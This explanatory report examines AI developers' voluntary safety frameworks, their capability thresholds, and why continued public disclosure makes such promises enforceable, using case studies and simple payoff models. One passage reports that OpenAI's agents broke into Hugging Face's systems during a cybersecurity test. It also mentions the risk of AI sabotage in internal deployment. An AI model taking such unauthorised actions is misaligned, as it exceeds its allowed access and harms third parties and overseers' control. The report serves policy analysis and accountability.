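# Disclosure by AI developers and why voluntary safety frameworks depend on it

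## What are voluntary safety frameworks, and what do developers publish about them?

A safety framework is a policy that an AI developer publishes on how it will assess and limit severe risks from its most capable models. Anthropic's is called the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind's the Frontier Safety Framework. These frameworks focus on large-scale harms. For example, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) counts a harm as "severe" if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if it costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars.

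No law required the first frameworks. California and the European Union have since introduced legal requirements, and in May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to explain how its practices fit them. Some of what developers release is therefore mandatory disclosure, which the law requires them to publish or give to an authority. The rest is voluntary disclosure, which they can choose to stop.

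### What a framework contains

A framework is a set of conditional promises. The developer names the domains in which a model could do severe harm and defines capability thresholds for them, which are levels of ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards. It commits in advance to what it will do if a model reaches a threshold, then tests its models against the thresholds. METR, a nonprofit that studies dangerous abilities in AI models, compared twelve frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) and found that the most common domains were biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research.

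OpenAI, for example, sets two thresholds for biology and chemistry, "High" and "Critical". A model is rated High if it gives a novice with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. It is rated Critical if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can carry out the whole production process without a human when connected to laboratory tools. Before releasing a High model, OpenAI must have security against theft and safeguards against misuse, such as training the model to refuse, monitoring users and restricting access. For a Critical model, OpenAI must have safeguards during development as well, and it promises to halt further development until it has specified what adequate safeguards would be.

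Developers cannot directly test whether a model would help a novice build a weapon, so they use proxy tests. For many of these, OpenAI sets an "indicative threshold" in advance, a score that would suggest the model may have reached the High capability level. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports the results for a model released in September 2026. On 322 questions about troubleshooting virology experiments, Astra scored 55.78 percent, above the threshold of 31 percent, which was roughly the score of an expert at the 80th percentile. On a test of repairing published laboratory protocols, it scored 41.36 percent, below the threshold of 54 percent. It exceeded the thresholds on two other tests, though on one of them only after OpenAI counted refusals as correct answers, and OpenAI suspected that both tests had become too easy to be informative. OpenAI still decided to treat the model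 as High as a precaution.

People use the scores to make a decision. At OpenAI, a group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group reviews the results and recommends what to do, the company's leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the decision.

Some developers commit to much more than others in their frameworks. All twelve frameworks in METR's comparison include deployment safeguards and some provision for accountability, but only nine have capability thresholds, nine have conditions for halting deployment, and eight have conditions for halting development. Cohere's framework mostly covers everyday harms such as malware and discriminatory outputs. METR's count predates February 2026, when Anthropic rewrote its policy to separate what it will do on its own from what it recommends for the whole industry.

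### How frameworks spread

METR introduced the idea of voluntary safety frameworks in 2023. Anthropic published the first one that September, and OpenAI (2023) followed in December with a trial version of its Preparedness Framework. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024), Google DeepMind also had a framework by the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024.

At that summit the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The signatories listed in the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) include OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Samsung, the Emirati company G42 and Zhipu.ai in China. Each company promised to publish a framework defining the thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable, and to do so before the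 next summit, in France in early 2025. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds.

In the seventh of the eight *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (archived by AGORA, 2024), the companies promise to be publicly transparent about how they implement the other commitments. They make an exception where the added danger or the loss of commercial secrets would outweigh what society gains. The details they hold back from the public "should" still go to trusted parties, such as their home government or an appointed body, "as appropriate".

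The text names nobody else to weigh the drawbacks of a disclosure against its benefits, so each signatory decides for itself. The companies say they "will" be transparent to the public but that they "should" share the rest with governments, which is a weaker commitment. Elsewhere they agree to explain what role outsiders play in checking whether they follow the framework, and to publicly announce and explain changes of approach.

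At the Bletchley Park summit, six months before the Seoul summit, four leading developers had agreed to let Britain's AI Safety Institute (since renamed the AI Security Institute) test their models before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* cites a Politico report from late April 2024 that three of the four had yet to do so. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who led the international scientific report on AI safety, welcomed the Seoul commitments but said that regulation would have to accompany them.

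Four more companies signed later. By December 2025, about ten months after the French summit, twelve of the twenty had published frameworks: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. METR's running list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, showed six signatories that had published nothing, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI. Of the other two, IBM had summarised its existing practices without writing a framework for severe risks, and Samsung had published a framework for on-device AI.

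### What developers disclose, and to whom

A framework tells readers what a company intends. For what the company then does, they depend mostly on other documents.

| Document | What it contains | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Framework text | Thresholds, planned safeguards, rules for decisions | The public |
| System card (at some companies, model card) | Tests, risks and safeguards of a model, published with it | The public; the company's decision-makers see fuller internal reports |
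| Risk report | A periodic account of the overall risk from a developer's models, including some it has not released | The public, with redactions; outside reviewers may see more |
| Incident report | An event in which a model caused harm or escaped its limits, or nearly did | The public, an authority, or both |
| Notice of revision | What changed in a framework, and why | The public |

The system card has the longest history. In 2018, Margaret Mitchell and colleagues, most of them at Google, proposed the model card, a short document to accompany a trained model that would list the model's intended uses and its measured performance for different groups of people. Astra's system card is a long technical report, much of it about weapons, hacking and whether the model stays within its instructions.

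Risk reports are newer. Anthropic made them a general requirement when it rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) in February 2026, and it commits there to explaining in the reports whether it believes the benefits of its models justify the risks. It redacts some details, such as those about training methods and the organisations it works with. The reports matter especially for internal deployment, a company's use of its own models, because Anthropic expects the danger of sabotage by an AI system to arise first in systems that AI companies themselves rely on heavily. Anthropic also aims to submit the reports to external review, in which an outside party with access to more information than the public assesses the developer's claims about risk. Since April 2026, the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees that helps govern it, has been able to request such a review and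 must approve the reviewer.

Revision notices vary in how much they help readers. Anthropic's (2026) record of changes to its policy has a dated entry for each new version and, for four of the seven revisions up to May 2026, a link to a marked-up text that shows every altered word. Without a marked-up text, readers have to compare versions themselves to find silent revisions, which are material changes that the developer's own account of the revision leaves out.

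Developers also disclose information to their own staff. Any OpenAI employee may ask for a summary of a model's test results and the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation, within limits for highly sensitive material. Employees may also report suspected breaches of the framework. Anthropic has a comparable channel, which it expanded in early 2026 to include informal questions.

Developers mostly read the same disclosures about their rivals as the public does, and they use them in their own safety decisions. When OpenAI's advisory group judges whether safeguards are sufficient, it considers other developers' models that have crossed the same thresholds and "any public evidence" of how those developers protect them. This reflects the idea of marginal risk, which is the risk that one developer's model adds to what other developers' models already pose. Some frameworks go further and include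 competitor-dependent commitments, which are promises whose force depends on what rivals do.

### One model from threshold to report

GPT-6 Astra was the first model OpenAI placed at the Critical level for cybersecurity, and the public record of how it reached that level is unusually full.

The threshold had been public since April 2025. A model reaches it if it can find and exploit zero-day flaws (flaws unknown to the software's makers) of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. As in biology, OpenAI would then halt further development until it had specified safeguard standards for that level. OpenAI added that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the threshold.

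OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on August 7, 2026, that the company could not rule out that Astra had reached the threshold, a conclusion it had come to the night before. The announcement said that OpenAI was isolating test environments, encrypting the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), monitoring all the model's work as an agent, and pausing internal activities that did not yet meet the stricter rules. It included no test scores and did not say whether OpenAI had by then specified the Critical standards that the framework makes a condition of further development. Strictly, the framework's halt on development applies only once a model has reached the threshold, and OpenAI had not yet said that Astra had.

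OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on September 1, included the first results and an account of delays. Some weeks earlier, OpenAI's agents had broken into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test. Astra was not involved. OpenAI wrote that it then paused some training for two weeks, including some of Astra's, and held back certain larger training runs for longer, restarting a large one on August 28. The public cannot observe training runs, so it had only OpenAI's account of these pauses.

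On September 3, OpenAI released Astra with its system card and *Safety overview* (2026), a seven-point summary for general readers. The card gives details that the earlier notices lacked. OpenAI's experts had Astra attack a widely used browser, supervising it without giving it ideas. Astra broke in after 29 hours, but the experts then found that this copy of the browser lacked some of its normal protections. Astra needed another 12 hours to break into the official release. It also compromised an operating system within 12 hours.

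The card also includes contrary evidence. Irregular, an outside security firm, found that Astra solved 86 of its 226 hacking challenges, against 34 for OpenAI's previous model, but saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Because the threshold is defined by hardened targets, this suggests that Astra may not meet it, but OpenAI took the more cautious reading. The UK AI Security Institute examined how easily people could monitor the model's reasoning. OpenAI acknowledges in the card that the institute had limited time and could not complete the tests in which Astra works as an agent.

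OpenAI withheld the names and configurations of the products Astra had broken into, and details of how the attacks worked, because some of the systems might still be vulnerable. It reported the flaws to the maintainers of the affected software. It showed its detailed scenarios for biological attacks only to selected outside parties. The chapter on safeguards is a public summary of an internal Safeguards Report, which informed the advisory group's recommendation and the leadership's decision to release. Readers of the card therefore see the conclusion but only an abridged version of the case for it. The framework allows OpenAI to redact or summarise what it discloses to protect safety or its intellectual property.

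OpenAI kept revising the card after release. On September 9 it expanded its discussion of the limits of its alignment tests, adding that observing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings, and it removed a chart it thought confusing. On September 22 it corrected Astra's scores on a health benchmark, which it had run with the wrong settings. It listed these changes, with dates, at the top of the document.

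## Why does a voluntary framework need continued disclosure?

No court or regulator enforces a purely voluntary promise. If a developer promises to hold back a dangerous model and then releases it, the consequences it faces depend on how other people react. Customers can go to a competitor, employees can object or resign, investors can sell, journalists can report the breach, and governments can pass a law. But they can react only to what they know, and they mostly rely on the company to tell them whether it ran the tests, what it found and whether its safeguards worked.

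The newest large pledge, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, relies heavily on such reactions. President Trump published it on September 29, 2026 ("super intelligence" is his preferred name for AI in general), and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed it. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, a Center for AI Safety newsletter, report that the companies agreed to monitor their models' capabilities, accept independent audits, and have a board-level committee review internal reports on their controls. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, reported that the White House had announced no enforcement mechanism and that Trump called the agreement "morally binding". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."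 A moral obligation works because people would think worse of a company that broke it. Customers and journalists can make little use of internal reports to a board committee unless the company also publishes something.

### A simple model of a costly promise

The following model is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented. Suppose that a promise is costly to keep, perhaps because it delays a release, and that the company would gain b by breaking it. Let d be the chance that a breach becomes visible to outsiders, q the chance that they respond if they see it, and L the company's loss if they do. The expected loss from a breach is d × q × L. A company that cares about nothing else keeps its promise when

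b < d × q × L

If b = 10, q = 0.5 and L = 100, then q × L is 50, and the promise holds only while d is greater than 10/50, or 0.2.

| Chance that a breach becomes visible (d) | Expected loss from a breach | Gain from a breach | What the company does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 20 | 10 | Keeps the promise |
| 0.3 | 15 | 10 | Keeps the promise |
| 0.2 | 10 | 10 | Is indifferent |
| 0.15 | 7.5 | 10 | Breaks the promise |

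Suppose the company at first publishes detailed test results with every model, so d is 0.4. It would lose 20 on average from a breach and gain 10. Later it publishes shorter reports, or publishes them months after release, and d falls to 0.15. The average loss is now 7.5, so the company comes out 2.5 ahead by breaking its word. The framework's text and the public's readiness to respond have not changed.

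Outsiders could in principle make up for poor visibility by reacting more strongly. With d at 0.15, the promise would hold again if q rose above two thirds or L above 133. But this has limits, because if d fell to 0.05, even a guaranteed response would bring the expected loss only to 5.

The company also has far more control over d than over q or L. It decides how much to publish, so a company that might want to break its promise largely sets the chance that anyone will notice. Outsiders can counter this by treating silence as a bad sign, but only if they know when to expect a report. In February 2026, Anthropic said it would publish risk reports every three to six months, so readers would notice a missing one. A company that has set no schedule can stop reporting without missing a deadline.

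A company's past openness is some evidence that it can be trusted, but d concerns a breach the company could commit now, and last year's system card describes last year's model. Since then the company may have trained a more capable model, relaxed its monitoring or found a way around a safeguard, and the old document would show none of this. In the example, keeping the detailed early reports on the company's website does not raise the chance that anyone notices a breach involving the next model.

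The gain from breaking a promise can also change. Anthropic wrote in the same announcement that it had introduced its ASL-3 safeguards, which are aimed mainly at chemical and biological weapons, without unreasonably burdening its operations. It warned that one company might be unable to put in place the safeguards for more capable models without collective action. If b rises from 10 to 25 in the model, d has to exceed 0.5, and the level of disclosure that was more than enough for the earlier promise is now too low. Companies therefore need to disclose more as their promises become harder to keep, even though they then have the most reason to disclose less.

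The model is crude in several ways. Breaches also come to light through leaks, outside researchers and accidents, so d never depends on the company alone. A hidden breach may harm a company more when it comes out than one the company admitted. Real promises are often too vague for anyone to say exactly when a company has broken them.

### What rivals and policymakers learn

Disclosure has uses besides enforcement. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024), a proposal from researchers at Google DeepMind, universities and policy institutes, sets out three goals for reporting. It should make government, industry and independent experts more aware of the risks, push developers towards better safety practices, and give policymakers enough visibility to respond to new dangers.

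Developers can learn from one another's reports. If one company reports an unexpected dangerous ability in its model, another can revise the thresholds in its own framework before its own models develop that ability. Kolt and colleagues also expect shared information to help companies write emergency plans, set up internal audits and screen customers. They want reports to include near misses, because the incident databases at the time covered only harms that deployed systems had already caused.

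Kolt and colleagues give four reasons a company might withhold information: a report could reveal commercial secrets, damage the company's reputation, expose it to lawsuits, or put it at a disadvantage if competitors stay silent. They therefore propose limiting who receives each kind of information. Only governments would receive details of how a company trains and deploys its models. Governments, independent experts and developers that contribute their own reports would receive information about risks, harms and safeguards. An incident report would describe the hazardous use without revealing the model's architecture or training data. Companies might also pay a deposit on joining and get it back in stages as they report in good faith.

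For voluntary schemes, the proposal also includes anonymous reports, which serve learning better than accountability. Rivals can learn from an incident without knowing whose model caused it, but customers need to know which company broke a promise before they can punish it. Similarly, a confidential report to a government may help officials write better rules without informing journalists, investors or the public. Kolt and colleagues would give governments versions that name the companies, so at least one audience could hold a particular company to account.

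Some evidence suggests that developers learn from what others publish. Anthropic points out that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its own, and that some companies have since built classifiers (programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers) like those it uses to block requests about biological weapons. This is Anthropic's account of its own influence, and the idea for such frameworks came from METR, so the others might have written theirs anyway. But they could hardly have borrowed details from a framework that Anthropic had kept private. Companies whose commitments depend on what competitors do have a further reason to read rivals' disclosures.

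Policymakers can use published frameworks as drafts. Several people said in Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* that voluntary commitments were fast and let policymakers see prototypes of possible policies in action. Anthropic says the principles behind the frameworks helped inform California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's code of practice, which call on developers to create and publish such frameworks.

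But policymakers need to know how the prototypes perform to decide whether self-regulation is enough. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that they have limited access to information about how developers test for and monitor emerging risks, and about how well different safeguards work. On the day of the accord, Trump praised the "tremendous self-policing" he had seen among developers, a claim that is hard to confirm or dispute without this information.

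### What outsiders could see of the 2023 White House commitments

The best evidence on how much outsiders can verify comes from an earlier set of voluntary commitments, which the Biden administration announced in July 2023. Seven AI companies signed at first, and nine more followed over the next year. The commitments included safety testing, security and public reporting. Soon after the announcement, Ee and O'Brien wrote in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* that it was unclear how much force the commitments would have without new legislation.

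Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, examined whether the companies had kept their commitments. They broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators based on the original wording and scored all 16 companies on each, making 480 judgements. They used only what the companies themselves had published by December 31, 2024, excluding leaks, press reports and outside analysis. Two of the researchers scored every item independently and agreed on 76 percent, and the whole team settled the rest.

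The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI came first with 83 percent, followed by Anthropic (80), Google (77), Microsoft (73), and Amazon and Meta (67 each). These six were the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, and they averaged 74 percent, while the other ten averaged 41 percent. Apple came last with 13 percent, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. Scores varied just as much by topic.

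| Commitment | Average score | Some of what lay behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Marking AI-generated audio and images | 92% | Half of the companies made no such models, and most of these passed automatically |
| Public reporting | 64% | All 16 reported what their models could do; five reported safety evaluations |
| Research on societal risks | 55% | Only Google and Inflection showed that they empowered their trust and safety teams |
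| Information sharing | 53% | All 16 belonged to a forum; only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government |
| Red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) | 35% | Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they covered all the listed risks |
| Work on society's greatest challenges | 35% | No company met the indicator on helping citizens understand AI |
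| Rewards for outsiders who report flaws | 34% | Eight companies scored zero |
| Security of model weights | 17% or 23% | Ten or eleven companies scored zero |

The paper gives inconsistent figures for model-weight security, 17 percent in the abstract and 23 percent in the results. They differ because the paper lists Palantir among the companies scoring zero in one place and with a perfect score in another. Model-weight security has the lowest result of the eight with either figure.

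Every company publicly described its model's abilities, which also helps to sell the model, but fewer than a third published the results of safety evaluations. Wang and colleagues also attribute the perfect score on reporting capabilities to market forces. If they are right, voluntary disclosure will be weakest where a result might deter buyers, which is the information someone checking a safety promise most needs.

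The low scores do not prove that the companies broke their promises. A zero means that the researchers found too little public evidence to show that a company had met an indicator. The company may have done nothing, or it may have met the indicator without publishing the evidence. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this, and note that only the commitment on public reporting obliged companies to publish anything. Companies can also have good reasons for silence, since a detailed account of how they protect their model weights might help a thief. Wang and colleagues still think that most companies could say more about their security without any downside, because for every indicator at least one company had published enough.

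The study measures visible compliance, which is close to d in the model, and leaves actual compliance largely unknown. This is a serious problem for accountability because outsiders cannot tell whether a silent company kept its promises, so the company gains nothing with them by doing so. If outsiders trust all silent companies, those that broke their promises escape any penalty, and if they distrust all of them, those that kept their promises get no credit for the expense.

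Scores can also be too high. The researchers gave credit for constructive steps even when a company's other actions worked against them. Meta earned the point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Companies sometimes claimed more credit than the researchers gave them. Meta said it had met the commitment on information sharing by publishing material about its models, but Wang and colleagues rejected this because the indicator required something beyond public disclosure. Salesforce cited its rewards for reporting software flaws but had not specified that they covered its AI systems.

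Wang and colleagues blame much of this on the design of the commitments, because the White House created no mechanism to monitor them or to tell the public how companies were carrying them out. They suggest that companies publish a report six months after making a commitment, describing what they have done about each part of it. They cite, as a good example, an Anthropic web page that lists the company's commitments alongside its actions, though they add that such a page does not show that the actions meet anyone else's standard.

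The 2023 commitments were broader and vaguer than today's safety frameworks, so the scores may not apply to the frameworks. Bengio and colleagues examined the frameworks and described them as the most detailed form of voluntary risk management that AI companies use, but judged their effectiveness uncertain. They wrote that outsiders have done little to assess whether developers comply, because most frameworks are recent, public information is scarce, and no standardised external audits exist. Of these problems, more disclosure would directly help only with the scarcity of public information.

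### Is disclosure really a precondition?

A framework could have some effect without disclosure. Even if a company never published its framework, managers could refuse to approve a launch until the tests were complete, and engineers could build safeguards because the rules called for them.

This objection is correct but incomplete. Anthropic reports that its policy made it treat safeguards as requirements for launching a model, and that the need to meet its own ASL-3 standard led it to develop more accurate classifiers. To include this effect in the calculation, let c be the amount by which a company's own staff and procedures reduce the gain from a breach, whether or not anyone outside hears of it. The promise holds when b − c is less than d × q × L. With c = 4 and the other numbers as before, d only has to exceed 0.12, so the promise still holds when d falls to 0.15. If c is greater than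 10, the promise holds with no disclosure at all.

Anthropic's experience is not a clean test of an unpublished framework, however, because its policy was public from the start. The company seems to think publicity helped the policy work. When it rewrote the policy in 2026, it added safety goals that it describes as "nonbinding but publicly-declared" and said it would openly grade its progress towards them. It also found that producing a public report on its safeguards in May 2025 had improved its understanding of the risks. Publication may therefore raise c as well as d.

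A bigger problem with relying on internal discipline is that outsiders cannot see it. A company where the safety staff can stop a launch and a company where they are routinely overruled may publish the same framework. Duball relates that in September 2026 *The New York Times*, which had seen company emails, reported that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about the cybersecurity of its models months before its agents broke into Hugging Face. A breakdown of internal discipline can therefore become public without voluntary disclosure. But leaks depend on somebody being willing to take a risk, and they are more likely to reveal a company's failures than to confirm that it kept its promises.

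Disclosure is much closer to necessary when outsiders rely on a framework. A legislature may decide not to pass a law because companies have promised to test their models, and a customer may build a product on a model because its developer has promised to secure it. Without current information about what the companies do, both are trusting the companies' goodwill. A law can compel companies to report this information, or a government institute can test the models itself. Where neither happens, voluntary disclosure is the main source, and if it stops, outsiders have little basis for relying on the promises.

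Disclosure is not sufficient either, even if everything a company discloses is true, which outsiders often cannot check. The company's commitments also have to be precise enough to break. Ee and O'Brien noticed that the 2023 commitments required companies to red-team their models but did not say how the results should affect the decision to release them. A company could have published alarming results and released the model the same day without breaking its commitment. Wang and colleagues found the same problem with the commitment to "protecting children", which could refer to anything from filtering a model's outputs to monitoring how young children use it.

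People also have to respond to what they learn. If q were 0.05 in the model, the company would lose 5 on average from a breach even if everyone were certain to see it, so it would still break the promise. Anthropic had hoped that when a model reached one of its thresholds, the evidence would persuade other companies and governments to act. By its own account, this mostly did not happen. Its models began to pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests were not enough to show that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial to get better evidence, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models are already available by the time such studies finish.

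## How do promises that depend on competitors use disclosed information?

A company that promises to keep its models safe regardless of what its rivals do only has to show what it is doing itself. If the promise depends on what rivals do, the company also needs information about them, and so does anyone checking whether the promise still applies. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all make some commitments in their frameworks depend on competitors, and Anthropic's framework does this in the most elaborate way.

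### Anthropic's 2026 rewrite

Anthropic's central promise used to concern only its own models. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the company committed "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" unless its safeguards would keep the risks below acceptable levels. On its face, this meant that Anthropic would stop if its safeguards were not ready, even if its competitors continued. But Anthropic could revise the policy, and had warned that it might do so if other developers did not hold to similar standards. METR's original 2023 proposal had recommended this sort of flexibility, provided that a company using it told its staff, its board and the authorities that its work was no longer safe.

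Anthropic replaced the promise on February 24, 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) explains that the total risk of a catastrophe depends on every developer. If one company pauses development to build safeguards while the others carry on without them, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the company that paused can no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. The world could end up less safe even though that company kept its promise. Anthropic added that this had not happened yet but looked likely enough to prepare for.

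For each capability threshold, the policy now lists what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors and, separately, what it thinks the whole industry should do. Version 3.4, which took effect in July, keeps this division, and Anthropic still listed it as the current text on December 2.

The two lists are nearly the same for weapons that a novice could make with a model's help, where Anthropic expects to meet its own recommendation continuously. They differ much more for AI that can automate AI research. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) recommends that a developer make a strong argument that not even a team backed by a leading state could use or steal the model to cause a catastrophe. The argument should also cover malicious insiders, including the chief executive. Anthropic itself plans to fund ambitious security research, log all critical development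 work and have AI search the logs for threats, test its models' alignment, and report on the results. It could do all of this without meeting the recommendation, and it writes that it cannot by itself guarantee the safety of AI this advanced.

Whether the change was wise depends partly on what a lone pause would achieve. If rivals would carry on, a careful company that paused would lose influence for little gain in safety. If a pause would alarm governments or embarrass rivals into following, Anthropic gave up something valuable. Its ambiguous results on biological risk had persuaded few people, which suggests that many would have treated a pause as a false alarm. But a company gives up much more by stopping work than by publishing test results, so people might take a pause more seriously.

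Another defence of the change is that it encourages candour. Under the old rule, finding that a model had crossed one of the highest thresholds could have forced Anthropic to stop for a long time, perhaps years, because nobody knew how to build the required safeguards quickly. That gave the company a strong reason to conclude that its models were still below those thresholds. It is easier to be honest in a risk report that only has to describe the danger. However, the company also no longer has to do much in response to an alarming report.

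In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute, narrowly side with Anthropic. They write that being honest about constraints is better than retaining commitments that a company will not follow in practice. But they fear that other companies will use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own promises, and note that the new reports still rely largely on what Anthropic says about itself. Their verdict depends on how Anthropic carries out the policy and how its competitors react.

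Anthropic hopes for what its chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls a "Race to the Top", in which a leading company's safety practices attract staff and customers and so push rivals to copy them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) concedes that this strategy works best for a company in the lead, and that being ahead also speeds up the field. The AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) replies in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic therefore draws others into two races, one towards superintelligence and one towards safety practices that he considers badly inadequate. If he is right, rivals that copy Anthropic's safety practices will still fall short, even if they can see exactly what Anthropic does.

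Anthropic still paused after dropping the promise. In April 2026 it clarified that it remained free to halt development whenever it saw fit, and in November it did something close to that. It delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to the essay's paragraph on the decision, reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. It also paused general releases of new advanced models, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026).

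This is some evidence that Anthropic will accept a disadvantage without a rule requiring it to. It is weaker evidence of what the company would do if adequate safeguards took years. Amodei still calls stopping AI development "infeasible and undesirable", mainly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

### What Anthropic would have to know about its rivals

Anthropic did keep some promises to delay, but it tied them to its competitors. An appendix to version 3.4 describes three situations.

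| Situation | Evidence required | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is in the lead: it has, or will very soon have, a "highly capable" model | "Clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have one | To delay development and deployment until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Competitors have strong safety measures | "Strong evidence" that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk | To match or exceed their overall protection, as far as it can tell, and to delay until it does |
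| A competitor has a better safeguard | "Strong evidence" that the safeguard is a significant improvement on Anthropic's and that Anthropic could adopt it at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying anything |

Neither promise to delay applies until a model is "highly capable," which is a demanding condition. A model qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles for reasons that probably include automated research and seems likely to accelerate further. In July, Anthropic clarified that a steady or slowing overall pace would not count, even if progress would have been far slower without AI tools.

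Even then, the evidence may be hard to get. To know that it is in the lead, Anthropic has to establish that no competitor is training a comparable model or using one internally. It cannot infer this from a rival's silence, because a company with a powerful secret model may publish the same amount as a company without one. Anthropic is also unlikely to have such a lead now if Amodei is right that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

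The promise to match careful competitors depends on even more information. A company can test a competitor's public model, but it cannot see how the competitor guards its weights or monitors its staff. The condition also covers all relevant competitors, so a single secretive company can prevent it from being met. Anthropic admits in the appendix that "in many cases, we will not have enough information" to tell whether a situation applies, and that it will have to use its judgement.

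Anthropic's policy contains no firm promise to delay in the case that worries the company most, a close race in which at least one competitor is careless. If Anthropic considers the industry-wide risk high but justifies continuing on the grounds that its own marginal contribution is small, it must explain in its risk report how its models and safeguards compare with those of competitors, how the comparison affected its decision, and what it did to warn the public and press for regulation. Its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the report if this argument plays a major role. Anthropic also promises to admit when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if its own contribution is small.

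### How OpenAI and Google DeepMind treat a careless rival

Under its April 2025 Preparedness Framework, OpenAI keeps its promised safeguards by default. It may lower its requirements in an area only if it rigorously confirms that another developer has released a system with High or Critical capabilities and no comparable safeguards, and judges that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must then publicly acknowledge the change, keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's, and share information to support the claim that they are stronger.

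When a company doesn't know what its rivals are doing, OpenAI's clause keeps the safeguards in place, while Anthropic's appendix leaves the company to follow its own plan and judgement. A competitor's secrecy therefore makes it harder for OpenAI to relax its safeguards and easier for Anthropic to proceed. As written, OpenAI's version gives the public more protection, and the duty to announce an adjustment would at least alert outsiders to it. But OpenAI decides for itself whether it has confirmed the rival's conduct, and comparing two companies' safeguards would require details that neither normally publishes.

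The clause may not last in this form. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August 2026 that OpenAI was rewriting the framework. OpenAI was still using it to classify Astra on September 1. On November 18, OpenAI published a new framework for managing safety over a model's whole life, according to InfoQ's Chinese-language report *真希望谷歌把他们碾碎* (2026).

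Google DeepMind's wording is looser. In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, the company reasons that some protections have much less value to society if only one developer applies them, so it recommends them to the whole industry and notes that its own adoption may depend on whether others adopt similar measures. That version doesn't specify what evidence about other developers the company would need. It also doesn't require the company to announce that it has held back for this reason, so readers would struggle to tell whether it had done so.

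### An example with two developers

The example below uses invented numbers to show how good disclosed information about a rival has to be. Two developers each choose to be careful or fast, and neither sees the other's choice beforehand. The table gives the payoff to one of them.

| | Rival is careful | Rival is fast |
|---|---|---|
| Developer is careful | 4 | 0 |
| Developer is fast | 3 | 2 |

Both developers do best if both are careful, but a developer that is careful alone gets nothing. Let p be the probability that the rival is careful. The expected value of being careful is 4p, and the expected value of moving fast is 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. Being careful is the better choice when 4p > 2 + p, or p > 2/3.

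Suppose the developer starts with p at 0.5, so it would choose speed. Careful companies manage to publish a convincing safety report 90 percent of the time, and careless ones 30 percent of the time, perhaps by choosing flattering tests. Out of 100 rivals, 45 of the 50 careful ones and 15 of the 50 careless ones would therefore publish a convincing report. If the developer's rival publishes one, p rises to 45/60, or 0.75. Care is now worth 3 and speed 2.75, so the developer chooses care.

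If careless companies can produce a convincing report 60 percent of the time, the probability that a competitor with such a report is careful rises only to 45/75, or 0.60. Care is then worth 2.4 and speed 2.6, so the report doesn't change the company's choice.

| How often a careless company can publish a convincing report | Probability that the rival is careful if it publishes one | Probability if it does not | Best choice after a report |
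|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.75 | 0.13 | Care |
| 45% | 0.67 | 0.15 | Either |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | Speed |
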